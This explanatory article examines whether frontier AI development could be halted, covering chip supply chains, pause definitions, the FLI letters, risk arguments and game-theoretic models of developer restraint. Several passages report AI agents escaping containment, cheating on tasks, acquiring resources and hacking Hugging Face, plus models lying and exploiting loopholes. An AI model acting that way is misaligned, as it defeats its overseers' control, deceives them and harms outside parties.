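# Halting frontier AI development, and assigning responsibility when no single actor controls it

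## Who controls frontier AI development, and what stopping it could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A developer is a company or other body that trains such models. As of late 2026, most of the leading developers are American: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek compete with them and publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run.

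In September 2026 the heads of four American developers endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but none of them can slow the field alone. A frontier model depends on chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, chip factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and data centres that the developer often rents, and several governments could forbid one step or another. Whether anyone could stop the work, and who should answer for its harms if nobody can, depends on what each of these parties can do.

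### How a frontier model is made

Training a frontier model requires AI accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, though Google designs its own. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the processors with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro then build the units into servers.

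Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each step is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the yardstick of American antitrust agencies. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the suppliers' shares of a market, then

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Dividing 10,000 by the result gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same figure. EUV lithography scores 10,000, which means it has one supplier. Advanced packaging scores 8,100 (about 1.2 suppliers) and high-bandwidth memory 4,174 (about 2.4). Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the use of frontier models about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms. The last figure is a rough proxy because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to many models. The gap between the two ends of the chain is so wide that a better measure would probably not close it.

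Akimitsu adds that an upstream input usually makes up a small share of the final product's cost. Raising the input's price therefore changes little, but withholding it can stop production. This is why proposals for a halt often start with chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) bases its case for halting chip supply on there being only a handful of factories, packaging plants, memory makers and lithography suppliers.

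Each of these suppliers can refuse an order, and governments can forbid a delivery. The United States restricts deliveries through export licences. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 banned its export to the United States. Suppliers resist such measures. When members of the US Congress proposed further limits on lithography sales to China, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that the limits would speed up China's work on competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has money at stake, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year. But the argument holds whatever ASML's motive, because a customer who cannot buy a machine has a strong reason to learn to build one.

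The servers run in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. According to Akimitsu, a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, so a utility can delay a data centre for reasons unrelated to AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute (here, the computing capacity to train or run models) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter and that of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

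OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, has also begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI noted in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so some developers now rent from their rivals. A provider could interrupt a customer's training very quickly by cutting off access, but it would break a contract and lose the customer. Access to cloud computing is therefore a bottleneck separate from chip ownership, a point that *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also makes.

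The developer first pretrains the model, adjusting its parameters on a vast amount of text until it predicts text well. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as a computer program that passes its tests. Improvements increasingly come from refinement after pretraining, according to an international scientific assessment covered in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Management can stop any of this work, and employees can too, to a degree. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points to cases in which AI staff deterred their employers from particular projects.

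Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, sometimes giving outside evaluators access. It then either offers the model as a service, which it can withdraw, or publishes the weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. Running a service also requires compute. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users, so its cloud providers could block a release as well as a training run.

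### Four forms of diffuse control

Control over frontier AI development is diffuse, meaning that many parties shape it and none can determine its outcome or stop it alone. This is true even of ASML, the only company that makes EUV machines. If ASML stopped all deliveries, TSMC would still have the machines it has bought, and developers could keep training models on the chips already in data centres. A supplier's refusal limits how fast capacity grows but has little effect on what developers can do today.

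Control is split among rival developers, each of which can stop only its own work. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI used compute equal to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap heavily. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute, and all five together probably used less than half. If OpenAI had shut down all its compute that December, at least 85 percent of the world's total would have kept running, much of it at companies that could hire OpenAI's staff. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin described the result as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance about the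 other.

Among rival states, by contrast, only two matter much. When Akimitsu grouped frontier models by the country of the organisation that made them, the index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, which is more concentrated than an even split between two countries. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American ones released 68. Counting models overstates China's position, given how little of the world's compute its companies own, but it does show that a halt confined to one country would leave a large industry running in the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted in September that, as a consequence, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

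The supply chain spreads control among parties that are not competing to build the same thing. For example, Washington, Beijing, TSMC and Nvidia could each block exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a TSMC-made accelerator for training and running advanced models. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing export applications case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Beijing then withheld approval for large-scale imports, and around 600,000 H200s sat in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping them. Yet the blockage did not stop Chinese AI development. Several Chinese internet companies had already obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed.

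The same month also showed how quickly a state can restrict access to chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), announced controls on the use of advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Within a week, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to all of those countries except Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries*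 (2026). This is good evidence that Washington can redirect chips at short notice, but weaker evidence that it could halt AI development, because the rule exempts many American-owned buyers in the five countries and does not restrict developers in the United States.

Control can also be diffuse inside a single company. A developer's management has the formal authority to stop any project, but using it becomes more complicated when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, write much of the code and run many of the experiments. Managers can still cut the power, but they may not know what is running or why, and a refusal by human staff matters less when the staff do less of the work. These problems would be greatest under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Evidence that agents weaken a company's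 control is thin so far. Martin wrote that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology" when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. That incident shows that a company can lose track of its agents for a while, but not that it would be unable to stop them.

A single measure is unlikely to deal with all of this. An agreement among American developers would not bind Chinese ones, and a treaty between the United States and China would do little about agents whose managers cannot follow what they do.

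### Halt, pause, ban, cap and pacing

People who want AI development to stop or slow down use the terms for this loosely, often calling the same proposal by two or three names. The terms differ in what activity stops, who has to stop it, what triggers the stop, how long it lasts, and what ends it. "Halt" is the general term for stopping any defined part of frontier AI development.

| Term | What stops | For whom | What triggers it | How long it lasts | What ends it |
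|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Any defined part of development | From one developer to all | A choice, an agreement or an order | Any length | Depends on the kind of halt |
| Pause | As for any halt | As for any halt | As for any halt | Until a set date or a stated condition | The date arrives, or someone judges the condition met |
| Ban | As for any halt | As for any halt | As for any halt | Indefinitely | Nothing planned; only a new decision |
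| Cap | Work above a measured ceiling, such as a limit on training compute | Every developer under the ceiling | A developer reaches the ceiling | As long as the ceiling stands | Whoever set the ceiling raises or removes it |
| Pacing | Nothing; capabilities grow more slowly | Developers that agree, or that a state compels | Usually a judgment that safeguards are falling behind | Open | Safeguards catch up, or the participants give up |

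A pause differs from a ban in its duration and ending. The word "pause" doesn't imply the other three answers, so whoever makes the proposal has to give them.

A compute cap can either halt development or pace it. Suppose that governments forbid any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For a developer already at that level, the cap halts larger runs. If the ceiling doubles every year, the cap paces development instead. Martin's explanation of why the industry prefers pacing also depends on definitions. According to Martin, many in the industry assume that someone will build whatever can be built, so they consider an "indefinite" pause impractical and hope instead to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up. An indefinite pause with no condition attached is a ban as the table defines it, and the objection has less force against a six-month pause.

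### The open letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked for a "public and verifiable" pause that included all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

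The letter answers most of the five questions. The activity to be paused is training above a threshold, and the parties are all laboratories, in practice a very small number. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute added that other research and systems already on the market could continue. It conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" needed a measure and suggested the total computation in a training run. The letter is less clear about when the pause would end. It sets a minimum of six months but does not settle whether the pause should continue if the protocols are not ready by then. It also does not name a verifier. Fortune (2023) called the proposal a six-month "ban", but it was not a ban in the table's terms.

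More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when the press reported on it. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had advised on the text. The institute had to remove some false names added by pranksters. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment on the first day, and no leading developer then announced the pause. Musk now heads one of the five developers on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI's data centres grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI notes that a developer with a million H100 chips could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once, and OpenAI had well over a million by the end of 2025.

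The institute did win attention, and it cited UNESCO's call for a global ethical framework as an early result. It had also quoted OpenAI's suggestion that leading developers might one day agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and replied that the time had come. The institute used a sentence about pacing to argue for a pause, so the two ideas were already being conflated in 2023.

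### The Statement on Superintelligence of 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is one sentence long and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in".

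Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called the proposal a ban. Russell, who signed the Statement, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Russell is closer to the definitions above, under which a halt that ends on a stated condition is a pause. However, the Statement only rules out lifting the prohibition before both conditions are met. It does not promise to lift the prohibition once they are, and it names nobody to decide whether they have been. If scientists never agree, the pause becomes a ban in practice.

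The target of a halt is harder to define than it was in 2023, when a developer could compare a planned training run with an existing model, GPT-4. Superintelligence did not exist, and the institute described it in two ways. The context printed with the Statement refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the launch announcement by Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, requires only that it outperform all humans at "most" of them. A developer could train ever larger models and maintain, perhaps sincerely, that none of them was superintelligence.

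An unusual mixture of people signed, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and Meghan. In an American poll that the institute published at the same time, 64 percent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because a person can want regulation without opposing the race.

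The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories soon after the launch, and by August 2026 there were 134,015. Politicians took up the subject in September 2026, mostly in milder terms. Senator Bernie Sanders pushed for a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal. World leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their call on the institute's behalf and asked for practical solutions. Four days later the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), asked for a narrower and more immediate limit in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. A public campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, now collects signatures for pacing in the form of a "global slowdown through international agreements".

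### When releases stop and training continues

Suppose a developer announces a pause and releases no new models for six months, but continues pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments internally. The announcement is accurate under the definition of a pause, because a defined part of development has stopped until a set date. The developer has not paused by the standard of the 2023 letter, which covered training and left existing products alone.

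A six-month halt to releases would have some value, because it would keep new abilities away from people who might misuse them and prevent the spread of new open weights, which cannot be recalled once they spread. It would not slow recursive self-improvement, which a developer can pursue without customers. The agents in the Hugging Face incident broke out of a contained environment, and it is not clear that a halt to releases would have prevented that. When the six months ended, the developer might hold a model a generation or more ahead of anything the public had seen, and outsiders would have had less chance to study the steps in between.

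A developer could stop all new pretraining and keep releasing models improved through reinforcement learning. If regulators measured only pretraining compute, they would record a complete stop while capabilities kept rising. A developer that says it has stopped training therefore needs to say whether it means pretraining, reinforcement learning or experiments, since chips freed from one can be used for the others.

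## The argument for a halt, premise by premise

The case for a halt rests on four premises:

1. Continued frontier AI development carries a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. The risk falls if safety work gets more time.
3. A halt would supply time that people could use.
4. The costs of a halt are smaller than the risk it removes.

Amodei accepts that the risk is serious and that more time would reduce it, but rejects a halt and argues for pacing. Other critics doubt that the risk is as large as advocates of a halt believe, or think that society has better defences than slowing AI down.

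The argument also does not specify who has to stop. According to a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander opposes a campaign to make developers stop alone, but his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments. Even if stopping alone is a mistake because rivals would catch up, the case for a general halt can still succeed.

### Premise 1: continued development risks catastrophe

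Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold this premise in an extreme form. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

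Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Four of its researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* why they expect things to go wrong. Engineers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can set these by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Models are also getting better at long tasks, and so at pursuing whatever goals they have. A system far more capable than people might disempower them to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Scher and colleagues add that developers have yet to solve far easier problems, such as stopping current models from lying to users and exploiting loopholes in their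 tasks.

These failures show that training produces behaviour nobody intended, but they are weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. The events of 2026 made that evidence somewhat stronger. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe how OpenAI's agents started breaking loose in May, coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and by July were hacking other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an attack would fall far short of extinction, but it would be enough to make the premise true.

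Many AI researchers share the concern. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 of them, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. People who build AI systems are not necessarily good at forecasting their effects, so the survey is better evidence that the worry is common than that the 10 percent figure is accurate. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent risk would be more than enough to justify stringent precautions. They point out that the nuclear industry takes such precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

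In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change limits AI's effects more than capabilities do. They criticise AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest opponents for ignoring these bottlenecks. They favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and treat alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) as one defence among several. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that keeping AI under control does not require drastic policy interventions.

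The bottleneck argument is strong where AI needs somebody's cooperation, as it does to practise law or get a drug approved. It is weaker for an attack, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for an organisation to adopt them. Resilience would help after an attack of that kind, because engineers can repair and restore computers, but not after extinction. Kapoor and colleagues' argument therefore depends on extinction being very unlikely, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is very likely.

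Some of this disagreement depends on how soon AI could take over AI research, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended research. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research and development. In *Crunch time is now more than ever* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström took the study to mean that recursive self-improvement is much nearer than people had believed. Both findings could be right, because even before AI can choose good research questions itself, it may greatly speed up the researchers who choose them.

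### Premise 2: safety work needs more time

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do all these things, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes the risk of a serious failure would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers spent that time on alignment.

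The time has other uses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face attack that society might need time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Against hacking, that would mean finding and fixing vulnerable software before attackers reach it. More than 1,300 employees of American developers have asked the government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. Amodei also wants more public deliberation.

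A halt could scatter the people best able to do this work. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, therefore proposes that a developer that pauses should move its capability researchers to alignment and products rather than dismiss them.

Amodei's argument about 2023 holds for alignment experiments. But that year's open letter called for using the pause to develop shared safety protocols, which can be written without a model capable of deception. Developers could also have started admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, as Amodei now proposes. A pause in 2023 might have produced little alignment research but still led to better institutions by 2026.

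A harder problem for everyone who wants more time is that today's models may be too simple to teach researchers about superintelligence, just as the models of 2023 may have been too simple to teach them about those of 2026. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only at levels of capability where humanity could not recover from a failure. They want a halt to last until the critical problems are solved, potentially decades, so one or two years would probably not satisfy them. But a long halt would also prevent researchers from observing the systems they are worried about. They would have to find methods that work on current models and carry over to much stronger ones, and nobody knows how many such methods exist. More time seems likely to help with the next generation or two of models, but it is much less certain to help with superintelligence.

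### Premise 3: a halt would supply usable time

A developer can stop briefly. Altman said that the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The dispute is over whether a longer, more general halt would achieve something that pacing would not.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely could accept everything else he says and conclude that it is time to stop.

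In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks that slowing down is not enough. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. The car is doing 90 kilometres an hour and Amodei proposes to slow to about 50, but Häggström thinks the driver ought to stop. After reading about the short waiting period Anthropic adopted for its own models, he changed the 50 in his analogy to 85. *Stop AI Now*, by a former student of Yoshua Bengio, reaches the same conclusion. Since the cliff could be anywhere, people who wait to see it may not have time to stop.

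Driving more slowly delays the car's arrival at the edge and shortens its braking distance, but the driver must still see the edge in time to stop. In AI development, that would require tests that reveal a dangerous ability or hidden goal before the model can escape control, and a developer willing to stop in response. Amodei expects evaluators and alignment research to make these dangers easier to detect as development continues. Häggström expects no useful warning. If he is right, slowing down would delay the accident but not prevent it.

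Häggström's argument gives a good reason to stop training before the danger is visible, but stopping would not remove the uncertainty about the danger. It would be hard to say when to start again, because researchers would first have to learn enough from existing models to know when training could safely resume.

### The overhang objection

A halt could make the restart more dangerous. If factories keep making chips and researchers keep improving their methods while nobody trains new models, unused capacity builds up. People in the field call this an overhang.

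Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept growing at that rate through a two-year halt on training, quarterly sales at the end would be

2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25

times as high as at the start. The total stock of chips would grow by roughly the same factor if sales had been growing at that rate for some time. Better training methods would add to the effect. An older Epoch AI estimate is that they deliver about a threefold gain a year, as if developers had three times as much compute. Two years of that gives a factor of nine. Together with the extra chips, the first training run after the halt could then be equivalent to about 56 times the last one before it (6.25 × 9).

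Without a halt, developers might have reached the same level by the same date, but they would have built several models on the way and could have tested each one and corrected mistakes. After a halt, they could skip those intermediate models, which is the opposite of what people seeking more time for safety work want.

The calculation assumes that companies would keep buying chips at the same rate. They would have some reason to, because existing models need chips to serve users. But much of the investment is a bet on better models, and investors might withdraw if nobody could train them. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, predicts that a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long slump from which the field would struggle to recover. Opponents of a halt cannot fully rely on both objections, because a loss of investment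 large enough to cause a winter would also leave far fewer chips to form an overhang.

Advocates of a halt reply that it can cover chips and research as well as training. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better algorithms and track new chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* would halt chip supply. The limit on chips would have to be severe, because even if governments froze quarterly sales at their level on the first day of the halt, the stock would nearly triple in two years. Governments could instead let chips accumulate and cap training compute afterwards, raising the cap gradually. That would prevent a sudden jump for as long as they could enforce the cap.

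Research is harder to limit than chip production because developing a new algorithm doesn't require a factory. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find forbidden research. Their reply answers the overhang objection, but it expands a halt on a few companies' training runs into control over an industry and part of a science.

### Premise 4: the costs are smaller than the risk removed

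The most serious harm from a halt would probably be delayed medicine. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In a 2025 interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that he understood the stakes of moving too slowly, but that some of AI's dangers could threaten civilisation and nobody should risk them carelessly.

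A halt on training need not delay every cure. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, as Scher and colleagues intend, so patients would lose only what newer models would have added. New drugs must also go through years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up testing, which would save lives during a halt too.

A rough calculation shows how much extinction risk a halt would have to remove to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a two-year halt delays cures that would have prevented half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption about AI. The halt then leads to 60 million additional deaths, or about 0.7 percent of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, it is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who puts that probability at 10 percent would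 need to think that two years of work could reduce it by about a fourteenth.

The sum leaves out lost economic growth, which counts against a halt, and future generations, which count strongly in its favour. It shows why a high estimate of the danger is not enough to decide whether to halt. Someone who thinks extinction is 90 percent likely with or without two more years of research has less reason to support a two-year halt than someone who thinks the research would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5.

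*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses a simpler comparison, in which a taxi driver offers to jump a bridge that is starting to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sensible passenger would refuse. The benefit here is trivial, and a passenger taking a dying child to hospital might accept. But the driver at least asks, while AI developers have not asked the people whose lives they may be risking.

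Scher and colleagues admit the halt they propose would also hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead in AI. According to Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors think the disruption from AI will outweigh its benefits unless superintelligence comes later. On that view, much of what a halt appears to give up would not have been a gain.

A halt would do much more harm if development never resumed. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction and fears that a pause now would mean it is never built. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this unlikely because people would hardly forget such a valuable technology. Grace also thinks stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little. A slump in investment could well last for years, as wolajacy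 fears, but the published research and the demand for cures would outlast it. A halt seems more likely to become permanent if the people enforcing it come to benefit from it.

### Who would hold power during a halt

Enforcing a general halt requires the power to find chips, inspect data centres and stop researchers from doing certain work. A government could use those powers against its opponents. It could also exempt its own laboratories, and if they kept training in secret while everyone else had stopped, the government would have a monopoly on the most capable AI. Scher and colleagues, who want the United States and China to lead the enforcement, concede that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is lower than on the current course.

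Continuing development can also concentrate power. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises the idea that safety-minded companies should race to build dangerous AI first and then use their lead to make it safe. He objects to a small group in one country deciding who will be a second-class citizen in the world that follows. Scher and colleagues also warn that AI could help governments with mass surveillance, propaganda and police repression. A halt would delay better tools for these purposes, though governments would keep the ones they already have.

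The danger from enforcement depends partly on who can check the enforcer. Rival governments have more reason to expose each other's secret projects than a single government has to expose its own. A fixed end date would also reduce the danger, because the enforcer could not extend the halt just by declaring that AI was still unsafe. However, preventing an overhang would give the enforcer more power. Inspectors could look for large training runs by visiting data centres, but to stop work on better algorithms they would also have to monitor what scientists study and publish.

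## Why developers do not stop alone

A voluntary halt would need no inspectors or new government powers to enforce it, but the developer's rivals would have to believe that it had stopped and would stay stopped. A promise to stop is credible if keeping it will still be in the developer's interest later, or if the developer has made breaking it difficult or expensive, for example by handing over its chips or signing a contract with a heavy penalty. Otherwise rivals have little reason to rely on it.

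### How beliefs about risk change the game

Game theory studies choices where each party's best move depends on what the others do. Take two equally capable developers that must each choose between stopping and racing. If they choose alike, they share the market and each gets 50. If one races while the other stops, the racer gets 80 and the other 20. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Assume that there is no risk of catastrophe if both stop, a probability q if only one races, and a higher probability p if both race. Each developer's expected payoff is then:

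| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 50 | 20 × (1 − q) |
| Race | 80 × (1 − q) | 50 × (1 − p) |

Suppose both developers put q at 10 percent and p at 20 percent:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 50 | 18 |
| Race | 72 | 40 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 40, although each would have got 50 if both had stopped. Promises to stop don't help, because each developer would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

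Now suppose both put q at 50 percent and p at 60 percent:

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 50 | 10 |
| Race | 40 | 20 |

If the rival stops, stopping is now better (50 against 40), but if the rival races, racing is still better (20 against 10). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Each developer wants to stop, provided it has company. If it thinks the rival will stop with probability x, stopping is the better bet when

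50x + 10(1 − x) > 40x + 20(1 − x)

which is true when x is more than one half. Talk can be useful here, because it may raise each developer's confidence in the other above that level.

The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when 80 × (1 − q) falls below 50, which happens once q exceeds 37.5 percent. That threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 200 instead of 80, q would have to exceed 75 percent. These figures also score a catastrophe at zero, which treats human extinction as no worse than going out of business. If a catastrophe counts as minus 200 and racing alone is still worth 80, the threshold drops to about 11 percent. Two executives who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about whether to keep a promise, because they may value the outcomes differently.

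Both developers have to see the danger. If only one of them puts q at 50 percent, the other races anyway, and the worried developer's best response is to race too. It would stop alone only if joining the race made things much worse, which at that q means p above 80 percent. Amodei describes roughly this case when he writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely.

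A developer may also trust itself more than its rivals. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives the example of someone who sees about an 80 percent chance that things will go well if their own company moves quickly, but only 60 percent if another does. Even with no interest in profit, that person would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But every developer can believe this about itself at the same time.

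### Repeated play and slow detection

Developers face the choice again every month, so one that cheats today may lose its rival's cooperation later. This model uses the prisoner's dilemma numbers as monthly payoffs and, for simplicity, ignores that a catastrophe would end the game. Each developer keeps the agreement until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then both race permanently. δ is the weight a developer gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's.

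Keeping the agreement forever is worth 50/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats and escapes detection for k months gets 72 in each of those months and 40 in every month afterwards, which is worth

(72 × (1 − δᵏ) + 40 × δᵏ)/(1 − δ)

Keeping the agreement pays if 50 is at least 72 − 32δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ (72 − 50)/(72 − 40) = 0.6875

The gain from cheating, divided by the gap between cheating and open racing, must not exceed the weight the developer gives to the moment of discovery.

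If each developer discovers cheating within a month, δ only has to be about 0.69 for the agreement to hold, so even a fairly impatient company would keep its word. If δ is 0.95, the agreement holds when detection takes seven months (0.95⁷ is about 0.70) but not eight (0.66). A 10 percent chance each month that somebody gains a decisive lead and the game ends would lower the effective δ to 0.855 (0.95 × 0.90) and the longest tolerable delay to two months.

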